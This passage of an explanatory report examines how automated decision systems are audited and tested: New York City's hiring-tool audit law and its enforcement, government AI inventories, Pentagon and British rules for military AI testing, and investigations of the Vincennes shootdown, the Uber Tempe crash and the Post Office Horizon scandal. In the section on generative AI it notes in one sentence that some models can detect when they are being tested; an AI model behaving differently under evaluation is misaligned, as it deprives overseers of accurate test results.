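An employer with no posted audit has not necessarily broken the law. It might not use an automated decision tool at all, or might use one that the law doesn't cover. It might not know about the law, might be waiting for an auditor, or might have decided to keep a finished audit private. It might also have posted an audit that the students did not find. Several of these situations would be violations and others would not, but the employer's website looks the same in each case. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*, meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that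 don't.

The uncertainty comes mainly from how the city defined the tools. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, a tool is covered if an employer gives its score 40% of the weight and an interview and references 30% each, but the same tool is not covered at a second employer that gives the score and the interview 40% each. No public record contains these weights. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

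Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. A year of daily fines would cost at most $547,500, while an audit that reports a low ratio could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. In a companion study, some auditors said that clients had paid for audits and then declined to post them. Wright and colleagues found that one employer had taken down an audit with ratios below the four-fifths mark of 0.80, although they could not establish why. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits they found were below 0.80, which could reflect selective publication or tools that treat groups similarly.

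The AI Act handles scope somewhat better. A provider that considers its Annex III system not to be high-risk must document its reasons before putting the system on the market. Authorities can ask for this documentation, whereas New York has no written claim to examine. Systems that profile people cannot use the exemption, so it would not be available for the benefit model or most hiring tools.

### What the published audits can show

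Results in the larger collection were less favourable than in the first 18 audits. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.80 in 53% of audits. This doesn't contradict the earlier figure, because each audit reports many ratios and a single low one is enough to include an audit in the 53%. Some low ratios will also be due to chance, since many of the groups are small.

A high ratio may be just as misleading if the tool produces scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. The employer then interviews the 20 applicants with the highest scores, 16 men and 4 women. The selection rates are 16% and 4%, a ratio of 0.25, but the law requires only the calculation based on the median.

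Missing data can have a similar effect. In 83% of the audits, sex or race was unknown for some applicants, and in several this group outnumbered the people the audit counted. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing people could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* people have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between:

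s ÷ (a + x) and (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

In the city's worked example, the tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.84. Another 250 people have no recorded sex or race. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate would be 170 ÷ 640, or 27%, and the ratio would fall to 0.51. If the tool instead selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.27.

This method assumes that everyone missing belongs to one group, and with it, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.80. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing people had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%.

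Employers can also choose data that reveal little about their own hiring. The rules allow an audit to pool results from several employers that use the same tool, so the average could hide one employer's discrimination. If there is too little real data, an auditor may use test data. At least one audit used scores from a random-number generator, which would tend to give every group similar results however the real tool behaved.

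Comparisons over time are difficult too. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. Some employers had posted the new report at the old address, erasing the earlier one. The researchers could not find the date of first use in 86% of audits, although the law requires it. They recommend a central public archive with a standard format and a version number for each tool.

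### When the regulator checks

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies.

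The two reviews used the same public documents, so the difference came from how carefully the reviewers read them. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt list auditor independence, data and methods among the problems. They work for DCI Consulting, which performs these audits. All 32 companies had published something, so neither review gives an estimate for employers that published nothing.

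The department relied mostly on complaints and received few. Its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page invites people to report employers that used a tool without the required audit, but an applicant who never received a notice may not know that the employer used a tool. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 line to complain about a hiring tool, 75% of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

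The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. The lack of complaints is weak support for that view, given how hard it was to complain. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. Those it accepted included better handling of complaints and the use of interviews and demonstrations of tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

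The department's approach may be changing. WilmerHale's client alert *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among the department's priorities. The commissioner can also issue subpoenas. Subpoenaing the weights an employer gives each hiring criterion could settle whether the law covers the employer's tool, which can't be determined by searching the employer's website.

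### When governments check themselves

Public bodies face similar duties, often under policies they enforce themselves. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they launch a system, and to publish the results. The answers place the system on one of four levels, and higher levels bring stricter duties, such as having a person make the final decision. The published assessment lets outsiders see what a department expected and hold it to the duties for the system's level. It does not show how accurate the system is, and a low score may reflect answers that understate the system's impact.

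New York State's technology office issued a looser AI policy for state agencies, and the Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited the results in 2025. More than a year after the policy appeared, the office still had no inventory of the AI systems in use, according to Bay News 9's *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI* (2025). DiNapoli objected that the policy left agencies free to decide what counted as responsible use.

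BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight* reports that the audit also found no agency had regularly checked its AI systems for accuracy, bias or reliability. BABL AI sells such checks, so it has an interest in the finding. Only the Department of Motor Vehicles had its own AI oversight policy. As with the hiring law, the organisation that had the duty decided how far it extended, and the department had exempted its facial recognition system from review even though the state's guidelines clearly classed such systems as AI.

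New York City requires its agencies to report their algorithmic tools each year, and the March 2026 report listed a record number. But City & State New York (2026) notes that the city relies on agencies to report their own tools, so the increase could mean that agencies bought more tools or that they disclosed more of their existing ones. Purchase records could help an auditor tell which happened, because the finance office keeps them for its own purposes and they would include a tool that an agency left out of its report.

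## What armed forces require before an AI system is used

The EU AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes, so armed forces mostly write their own rules for AI. A wrong decision by one of these systems can kill people, and outsiders rarely see the evidence behind that decision. The United States has published its main requirements, and congressional auditors have examined how well parts of the Pentagon follow them.

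### What the Pentagon means by "traceable"

The US rules are based on five principles that the Defense Innovation Board proposed in October 2019 and the Secretary of Defense adopted, with changes, in February 2020. The table compares the wording in the Board's *AI Principles* with the adopted text, as printed in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023).

| Principle | The board's proposal (2019) | The adopted version (2020) |
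|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People use appropriate judgement and remain responsible for the development, deployment, use and outcomes of AI | The same, with care added to judgement and outcomes left out |
| Equitable | The department tries to avoid unintended bias that would harm people | The department tries to minimise unintended bias |
| Traceable | Technical experts understand the technology, how people develop it and how it operates | Relevant personnel understand these things |
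| Reliable | Each system has a defined domain of use, and testing covers its safety, security and robustness there | Each system has defined uses, and testing covers its safety, security and effectiveness in them |
| Governable | The system can detect and avoid unintended harm, and a person or an automatic mechanism can shut it down | The system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and the department can shut it down |

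The board's version of traceability required the engineering discipline to be advanced enough for technical experts to understand the department's systems. The adopted version applies to the systems themselves, and its "relevant personnel" can include commanders and operators as well as engineers. Both versions require an "appropriate" understanding but don't specify how much anyone must know, so an engineer might have to understand a great deal and an operator very little.

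Both versions also call for transparent and auditable methods, data sources and design documents, but neither mentions a record of individual decisions. A unit could therefore satisfy the principle with trained staff and complete design documents and still be unable to establish why its system marked a particular lorry as a target.

The principle doesn't specify who should be able to audit a system. Directive 3000.09 calls for technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit, which gives nobody outside the department a right to audit them.

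### Testing and approval under Directive 3000.09

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The design of both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve each target.

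Both kinds must undergo hardware and software verification and validation, then two types of testing. Developmental testing checks whether the design works as its engineers intended. *Operational test and evaluation* tests the complete system, with its users, under realistic conditions. Together, these steps must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work against an enemy who adapts to it, and that it will finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that can't stay within those limits must break off the attack or request instructions from the operator.

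The directive does not give a number for "sufficient confidence". Its definition of failure refers to reducing unintended engagements (attacks on people or things that commanders did not intend to target) to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. Under this definition, that does not mean seeking the lowest possible risk by never engaging a target. An under secretary is supposed to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive contains none. An auditor using only the directive as a standard could check that tests took place but could not judge whether the failure rate was low enough.

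The rules on changes are more exact. After the first operational test, the weapon's owner must test any change to make sure it hasn't weakened critical safety features. The directive also refers to a weapon's *operating states* and a matrix of possible moves between them. Suppose a ship's defensive gun can search, track or fire, and the approved version always tracks an object before firing. If an update lets the gun go straight from searching to firing, the matrix has changed, and the Pentagon's test director may order a new operational test of the whole system. This treats updates more strictly than Waymo does when it pools miles from all its software releases, but it depends on someone noticing that the matrix has changed.

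Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering at the first and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment at the second. Before fielding, the officials must verify that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions, that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves, that someone is monitoring for changes in its surroundings and inputs, and that lawyers have completed a review.

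An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. The directive does not define "substantially", so those who want to field an update have some room to decide that it needs no review.

Many weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised autonomous weapons that defend a manned base or ship by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles, and all semi-autonomous weapons. In urgent cases, officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review. The waiver covers the review and its criteria, but the separate section on testing still applies.

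Under these definitions, small differences in design can determine whether the senior officials review a weapon. A drone that picks a target and fires unless the operator objects within five seconds is autonomous, because it selects and engages the target without further action by the operator. If the same drone waits for the operator to select the target, it is semi-autonomous and exempt from that review. The directive doesn't cover software that isn't a weapon, which may include some systems that find objects in imagery for analysts, even when the analysts' work leads to a strike.

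The Pentagon does not appear to have replaced the 2023 edition by December 2026. In July, Tan (2026) still argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need an update because "autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning.

### Test data that the developer never sees

More precise instructions came in December 2024 with the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, whether or not they are weapons. It separates four sets of data:

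| Data set | What it is for | Whether the developer sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the model | Yes |
| Validation | Checking how well the model is learning and adjusting its settings | Yes |
| Test | Measuring the finished model's abilities and limits | Yes, so that developers and testers measure the same thing |
| Independent test | Measuring performance in operational use | No |

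The independent set must not share any examples with the other three. It must resemble real operations, draw on existing planning scenarios, and include kinds of case that were not in the model's training data. It should also allow for erroneous inputs. The testers keep it in reserve with the help of a *trusted agent*, someone the programme appoints to help build and maintain the test data, and they are supposed to enlarge it over time. Like the benefit agency's secret claims, a hidden set stops developers from fitting a model to the test, and enlarging it helps to keep it useful after they have seen which versions pass.

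Test plans must include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, which can give very different impressions of the same system. In a hypothetical test, a system examines 1,000 vehicles in drone footage, of which 100 are missile launchers. It marks 120 vehicles as launchers, 90 of them correctly.

- *Recall* is the share of launchers that the system finds: 90 ÷ 100 = 90%.
- *Precision* is the share of its marks that are right: 90 ÷ 120 = 75%.
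- *Accuracy* is the share of all vehicles it gets right: (90 + 870) ÷ 1,000 = 96%.

Accuracy is the least useful figure here, because only 1 vehicle in 10 in the test was a launcher, so a system that never marked anything would score 90%. Precision can mislead too, because it depends on how common launchers are. Suppose that in the war zone 1 vehicle in 100 is a launcher, and the system treats each kind of vehicle as it did in the test. Among 10,000 vehicles, it will find 90 of the 100 launchers and also mark 330 of the 9,900 other vehicles. Its precision is now 90 ÷ 420, or 21%, so nearly four marks in five are wrong.

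The requirement for operationally representative data is meant to catch this before anyone relies on the system. But an army may not know how common launchers will be in a future war. The statistical limits on testing also apply only if later cases resemble the tests, and an enemy can deliberately make them differ by adding decoys or covering launchers with tarpaulins. The manual therefore requires separate trials of deliberate attacks on the AI, such as *data poisoning*, which corrupts the data a model learns from, and *evasion*, which uses inputs designed to fool it.

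The manual sets no minimum recall or minimum number of test cases. Each programme defines its own criteria for an adequate test, as providers do under the EU AI Act.

### What testers may open, and what the developer must write down

Programme managers must give the military's testers access to the training data, its metadata and the model's technical specifications. The testers also help shape purchase contracts to secure the trained parameters, the training settings and access to the developer's computing environment. The testers need enough detail to evaluate the developer's performance claims. This access is close to the combination of white-box and outside-the-box access that Casper and colleagues want for auditors, and far more than most auditors of civilian systems receive.

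Access on this scale has to be written into the contract before the developer is paid. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal bodies for Congress, asked agencies whether they were ready to collect lessons from buying AI, which could include useful contract terms on data rights and testing. Defense Department officials said they were not, because the department's policies did not require it. One programme office may therefore repeat another's mistakes.

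Test strategies must also contain two short documents. A *data card* describes where a dataset came from, how people collected and labelled it, and what it is for. A *model card* gives the model's intended uses, its limitations and its measured performance under various conditions. For the launcher system, the data card might state that all the footage came from a desert in summer, which would warn a commander in a snowy country. A card can be complete and still be uninformative. Testers also need the data itself to check whether a card is accurate.

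The manual describes two ways the tested model may differ from the one in use. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce a different model each time. Engineers may also compress or convert a model to fit the hardware on a drone, and testers must consider the effects. The original Qwen model differs in the same way from the integer version that Sable proves. Test plans must track versions of both the data and the model, which lets investigators connect a test result to the system that soldiers carried.

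### Testing the operator along with the machine

Tests of a system that marks targets for a person must cover how well the person can use it as well as how accurate its marks are. The manual requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it operates outside the conditions it was designed for, and whether they notice unexpected behaviour in time to react. It also provides for measuring the mental and physical strain on operators.

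The launcher system shows how much this can change the result. Its 420 marks in the war zone include 90 launchers and 330 mistakes. Suppose rested operators reject 90% of the mistakes and wrongly reject 10% of the launchers. They pass on 81 launchers and 33 other vehicles, so 71% of the marks they pass on are correct. If tired operators reject only half of the mistakes, they pass on 81 launchers and 165 other vehicles, and the figure falls to 33%. A test of the model alone would not show this difference, because the model is the same in both cases. A trial with fresh volunteers in a quiet room would produce the 71% figure and might be of little use to commanders in predicting how tired operators would perform.

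Testing continues after the system enters service. Testers must make it possible to promptly detect *data drift*, a distribution shift that happens during use. Programmes must also decide in advance what will trigger new tests. Testers support measures such as automatic alerts and reverting to an earlier version.

Detecting drift is easier than measuring its effect. If snow appeared in 2% of the test footage and appears in 30% of this month's, software can detect the change without labels showing which vehicles were launchers. Checking whether recall has fallen requires those labels. A benefit agency can get its labels from caseworkers, but in a war nobody may ever inspect the vehicle that the system failed to mark.

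### The kinds of AI that the manual leaves out

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, or to generative AI, which includes language models. According to the manual, an update will follow when test procedures for these techniques mature. Until then, the department's general testing policy still applies, and Directive 3000.09 covers weapons regardless of the technique they use. But for a language model that plans a mission, testers have no equivalent of the four data sets.

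The exclusion was understandable in 2024, because it is hard to write down the correct answer to an open-ended request and some models can detect when they are being tested. The gap has since grown, because the systems GAO examined in the department included AI agents.

No update appears to have come out by December 2026. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) reports that the department planned to revise its weapon testing policies by the end of 2026. The department planned these revisions in response to recommendations to involve testers earlier, so they may not change how the manual treats generative AI.

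### British rules, NATO principles and legal reviews

Britain's nearest equivalent is Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), on dependable AI in defence, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers AI across defence, from logistics to weapons, and turns five principles from a 2022 policy paper into instructions for staff. The principles are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Each defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for how the organisation follows the rules.

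The British principle of understanding resembles the American principle of traceability. It requires relevant individuals to appropriately understand AI-enabled systems "and their outputs", and designers to build in the means for them to do so. Because it covers outputs, the principle comes closer to addressing individual decisions. However, an operator might understand a mark on a screen at the time and still leave no record that an investigator could use a year later.

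NATO's members agreed on six principles in their 2021 AI strategy: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. As in the US version, traceability means that people can understand and review a system through its methods, sources and procedures. NATO or the member state can carry out verification, so an ally's claim to follow the principles may rest on that ally's own assessment.

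The oldest of these requirements is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews as a matter of policy, both for new purchases and for modifications of a weapon.

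| Instrument | Force | What must happen before use | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon policy | Realistic tests, a legal review and, for some weapons, two rounds of senior approval | The acceptable failure rate |
| Manual 5000.101 | Pentagon procedure | Operational tests on data the developer has not seen | Pass marks, and how to test generative AI |
| JSP 936 | UK defence policy | Staff assess and manage the system's risks under named senior officers | How much evidence a given risk calls for |
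| NATO principles | Political commitment | No specific step | Testing and enforcement |
| Article 36 | Treaty duty for its parties | A decision on whether the law would prohibit the weapon's use | The method, the evidence and whether to publish |

Lawyers can review a conventional shell from its blast radius and accuracy, but for an AI system they need to know how it behaves, so their conclusion depends on the tests. Suppose they approve the launcher system for areas without civilian traffic because its precision was 75% in testing. If launchers were more common in the test than they are in the field, precision will be lower in use and the approval will be based on the wrong figure. Updates are a further problem because Article 36 does not mention modifications, and the state decides when a changed system counts as new.

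Outsiders can seldom check any of this. Article 36 does not oblige a state to publish its reviews, and only a minority of states are known to have a regular procedure for them. When a state announces that its lawyers approved a weapon but does not release the review, outsiders lack the record they would need to verify the claim.

### What ten parts of the Pentagon told the auditors

Evidence on how the US rules work in practice comes mainly from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. It examined Responsible AI, the department's programme for putting the five principles into effect. A 2022 plan set out 64 lines of effort for making the department's use of AI responsible, and by February 2026 officials had counted 378 uses of AI across the department.

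Between 12 June and 14 August 2025, GAO surveyed ten parts of the department for its report, asking each about one use of AI, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the report, lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies.

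Four respondents said that none of the requirements for their system matched any of the programme's six tenets, one of which is governance. Testers work from the requirements, so a system can pass every test without anyone having examined a tenet that the requirements leave out. Some of the four systems may still have had good safeguards that nobody had written into the requirements, so the answers don't show that the systems were unsafe.

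Seven respondents said someone would continuously monitor their system's outputs after it entered service, but three did not know. Six said their offices had identified operational risks, and four said they had not. However, EconoTimes reports that all ten had taken at least one step towards the governance tenet, and nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to.

GAO warned that these results don't generalise to the whole department. It did not select the ten cases at random, and they make up less than 3% of the known total. Even in a random sample, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The respondents also described their own organisations' work. The survey shows that these gaps exist in systems the armed forces chose to discuss with an auditor, but not how common they are.

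In the survey, a Marine Corps respondent said that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, where some of the most sensitive systems run. An Air Force respondent said that too little could be learned about the data, algorithms or characteristics of contractors' proprietary models. Bot Mutiny's account of these answers doesn't identify the contracts involved, but the answers describe the access problems that the manual's contract terms are supposed to prevent.

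Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that the office in charge of the programme had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. In April, 29 of the 64 lines of effort were unfinished. The council that coordinates the work had not met between late 2024 and August 2025, and officials in four parts of the department said collaboration could have eased problems they had during that period. GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing, and the department agreed to both.

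### Fast-track weapons and a smaller test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation independently oversees operational tests of US weapons, and the director's office approves test plans for major programmes and assesses the results. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop any work the law did not require and to cut its staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that this reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its list. Staff told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, some in fields they didn't know, and that the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls had grown.

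The civilian positions in GAO's table total 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The land warfare section fell from 19 to five. The oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, but this drop overstates the loss of scrutiny because some of those programmes had finished testing, merged or ended.

Oversight coverage is lowest for programmes on the *middle tier of acquisition*, a fast track that skips some of the usual steps. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, or about 14%, were on the oversight list in February 2026. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of them. Staff feared that the armed services could use the fast track to avoid certain tests.

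Directive 3000.09 closes part of this gap on paper, because its testing rules apply to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons on either track, even without the office's oversight. Without that oversight, the service that wants the weapon would run the tests and judge the results. GAO suggested that Congress consider explicitly requiring the office to oversee fast-track programmes.

### The case for speed and the testers' reply

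In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that calls for an "AI first" force on a wartime footing. As GAO summarises it, the strategy sets new timelines for AI development and requires the department to measure how new AI affects its missions. It also redefines part of Responsible AI to require models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. This makes a supplier's own restrictions, previously another check on how the military used a model, a reason not to buy it.

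The argument for speed is that delay also endangers soldiers. Rivals are investing heavily in military AI, and soldiers who wait for a fully tested defence against drones must face drones without it. In a November 2025 speech reported by Military Times, Hegseth said the department would accept more risk when buying weapons so that troops would face less in operations. Testing can't remove all risk, so at some point another month of trials will lead to more deaths than it prevents. But it is unclear from this argument when that point comes, and without test results nobody can estimate how much risk the department is accepting.

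GAO's December 2025 audit supports starting testing earlier. Programmes had told the auditors that problems found in testing contributed to their delays. Leading companies bring complex products to market quickly by involving testers from the beginning, testing in repeated rounds and asking users for their views throughout. GAO found that the Pentagon's policies for its fast track and for major programmes largely lacked these practices, and it made 13 recommendations. The department and the services accepted seven fully and five partly, and the Navy rejected one.

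This reply is persuasive about faults that engineers can find and fix during development. It is weaker on questions that testers can answer only by observing real users with the finished system, such as how often tired operators approve something the system has marked wrongly. The approach also requires testers, and the same department had just shrunk the office that employs many of the most independent ones. Neither side yet has results to support its case. GAO warned of a greater risk but did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with an undetected fault, though a smaller office is also less likely to find one.

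In August 2026 the test office removed all its public reports from its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*), and the public lost most of its direct access to the evidence. Two members of Congress wrote to Hegseth to ask why the reports were removed. The watchdog group POGO has put copies of the annual reports and oversight lists online. Armed forces have good reason to hide a weapon's weaknesses from an enemy, but the office had already cleared these reports for publication, and removing them does not bring any weapon into service sooner.

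## What records established after real failures

When an automated system fails in use, investigators have to rely on what it recorded and what people kept. Of the five failures below, two led to long official reports. In a third, courts convicted people based on incorrect records.

### An airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that also served military aircraft. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and fired two missiles about seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's report that day described an aircraft at 7,800 feet, descending and flying at 445 knots.

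The ship's combat system, Aegis, had recorded the encounter on magnetic tape. A courier took the tapes to a Navy laboratory, where analysts recovered nearly all the data. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the tapes with the crew's accounts:

| Shortly before the missiles hit | Crew's accounts | Tapes |
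|---|---|---|
| Altitude | About 7,800 feet and falling | Above 12,000 feet and rising |
| Speed | 445 knots | About 380 knots |
| Identification signal | A code linked to Iranian F-14s | Only a civilian code |

The altitude evidence was strong because it came from both the ship's radar and the airliner's own transmitter. Crew members on a nearby frigate, USS Sides, also remembered the aircraft climbing. The tapes showed the airliner inside its 20-mile-wide air corridor, a little over 3 miles from the centre. The Los Angeles Times' *Aegis Malfunctioned a Month Before Iran Air Disaster* reported that the Pentagon had first said the airliner was as much as 5 miles outside the corridor, but that its spokesman backed away from this claim as the tapes reached the laboratory.

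The military code is harder to explain. One operator had a separate display whose readings did not always enter the main system. The analysts found that the operator had probably left the display pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds after the airliner departed. The display may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground, but nobody could verify the source.

The tapes also do not show why crew members reported a descent. Navy medical officers suggested that a stressed operator, already convinced that the aircraft was an F-14, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. The inquiry also considered whether he had read out the distance and others had heard it as altitude. The figure of 7,800 feet does appear on the tapes, but only 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as the wreckage fell.

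The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives another explanation. Flight 655 was first track number 4474 and then became 4131, and the computer gave the old number to a distant US Navy jet. When the captain asked about 4474, he received accurate information about the jet, which was descending at 450 knots, instead of Flight 655. This account fits an entry in the 1988 timeline, which shows that an operator briefly called up track 4474 about two minutes before the launch, when it was 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots. The entry doesn't record whether the jet was descending.

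Investigators could not establish whether the captain or two other senior officers had called up the aircraft's altitude on their consoles, because nobody could extract data from that part of the system. The large screens in front of them couldn't display altitude in real time. The captain heard the wrong figure, although the correct one was available in time. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry, wrote that the captain's air-warfare adviser needed only a quick look at his own console to see the aircraft climbing.

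The reviewers disagreed about how much the last, mistaken report of a descent mattered. Crist thought it may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have settled the captain's decision, given the other signs of a threat and the shortage of time. More data from the ship would not resolve the disagreement, which is about what the captain would have done if he had heard the correct altitude.

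### A pedestrian the software kept reclassifying

On the night of 18 March 2018 an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with an operator behind the wheel. It struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data from Uber. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software made of her:

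| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
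| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. As a result, it never detected that the object had been moving steadily across the road for several seconds. The software's designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

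The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to hold off braking for one second in such cases, because the company worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the car could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

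This log shows that the sensors detected her in time and that the failure lay in how the software interpreted and acted on the data. Without it, investigators might have suspected that the sensors had missed her in the dark. The NTSB checked the log against separate recordings by the car's original Volvo equipment, and the two agreed on how the car had moved. The classifications appear only in Uber's data, so the Volvo recordings could not confirm them.

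The records also contradicted the operator's account. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet, which showed the route and let operators flag unusual events, moments before the crash. Video from inside the car shows her putting a phone in the centre console before the trip, and the tablet's log shows no interaction for the last 19 minutes. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the console. She last looked down 6 seconds before the impact, for 5 seconds.

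The video of the road was less reliable. Herzberg becomes visible in it only about 2 seconds before the impact, but investigators who visited the road at the same hour on later nights could see considerably further than the video showed. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

Uber and Volvo each estimated how other software would have responded before the crash. Uber had arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors and a constant walking speed, and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. Both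 companies were assessing their own products. The crash data gave them a realistic starting point but could not confirm either result.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of operators and its lack of measures against *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Investigators had to examine the company's policies, training and organisation to find that it lacked staff with a background in safety management, which the second-by-second data could not have shown.

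The classification log came too late to help Herzberg, but a supervisor watching the video from inside the car as it was recorded might have prevented her death. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, the camera had recorded the operator looking down for 26.5 seconds straight. The supervisor could have told the operator to stop the car.

### Accounts that courts presumed were right

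The UK Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system, in its branches in 1999. When Horizon showed more money than a branch had, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran it responsible for the shortfall. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* reports more than 900 incorrect prosecutions. Many of those convicted went to prison for theft or false accounting.

If Horizon's balance for a branch is £10,000 but the safe holds £8,000, we know only that the two figures differ. Someone may have stolen £2,000 or miscounted the cash, or the software may have recorded a transaction twice. The law required courts to start by assuming that the software was right.

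Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on computer evidence to show that the system was working properly, as the Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* explains. The repeal of section 69 took effect in 2000. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes the replacement as a presumption that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) traces this presumption to a 1997 report by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform.

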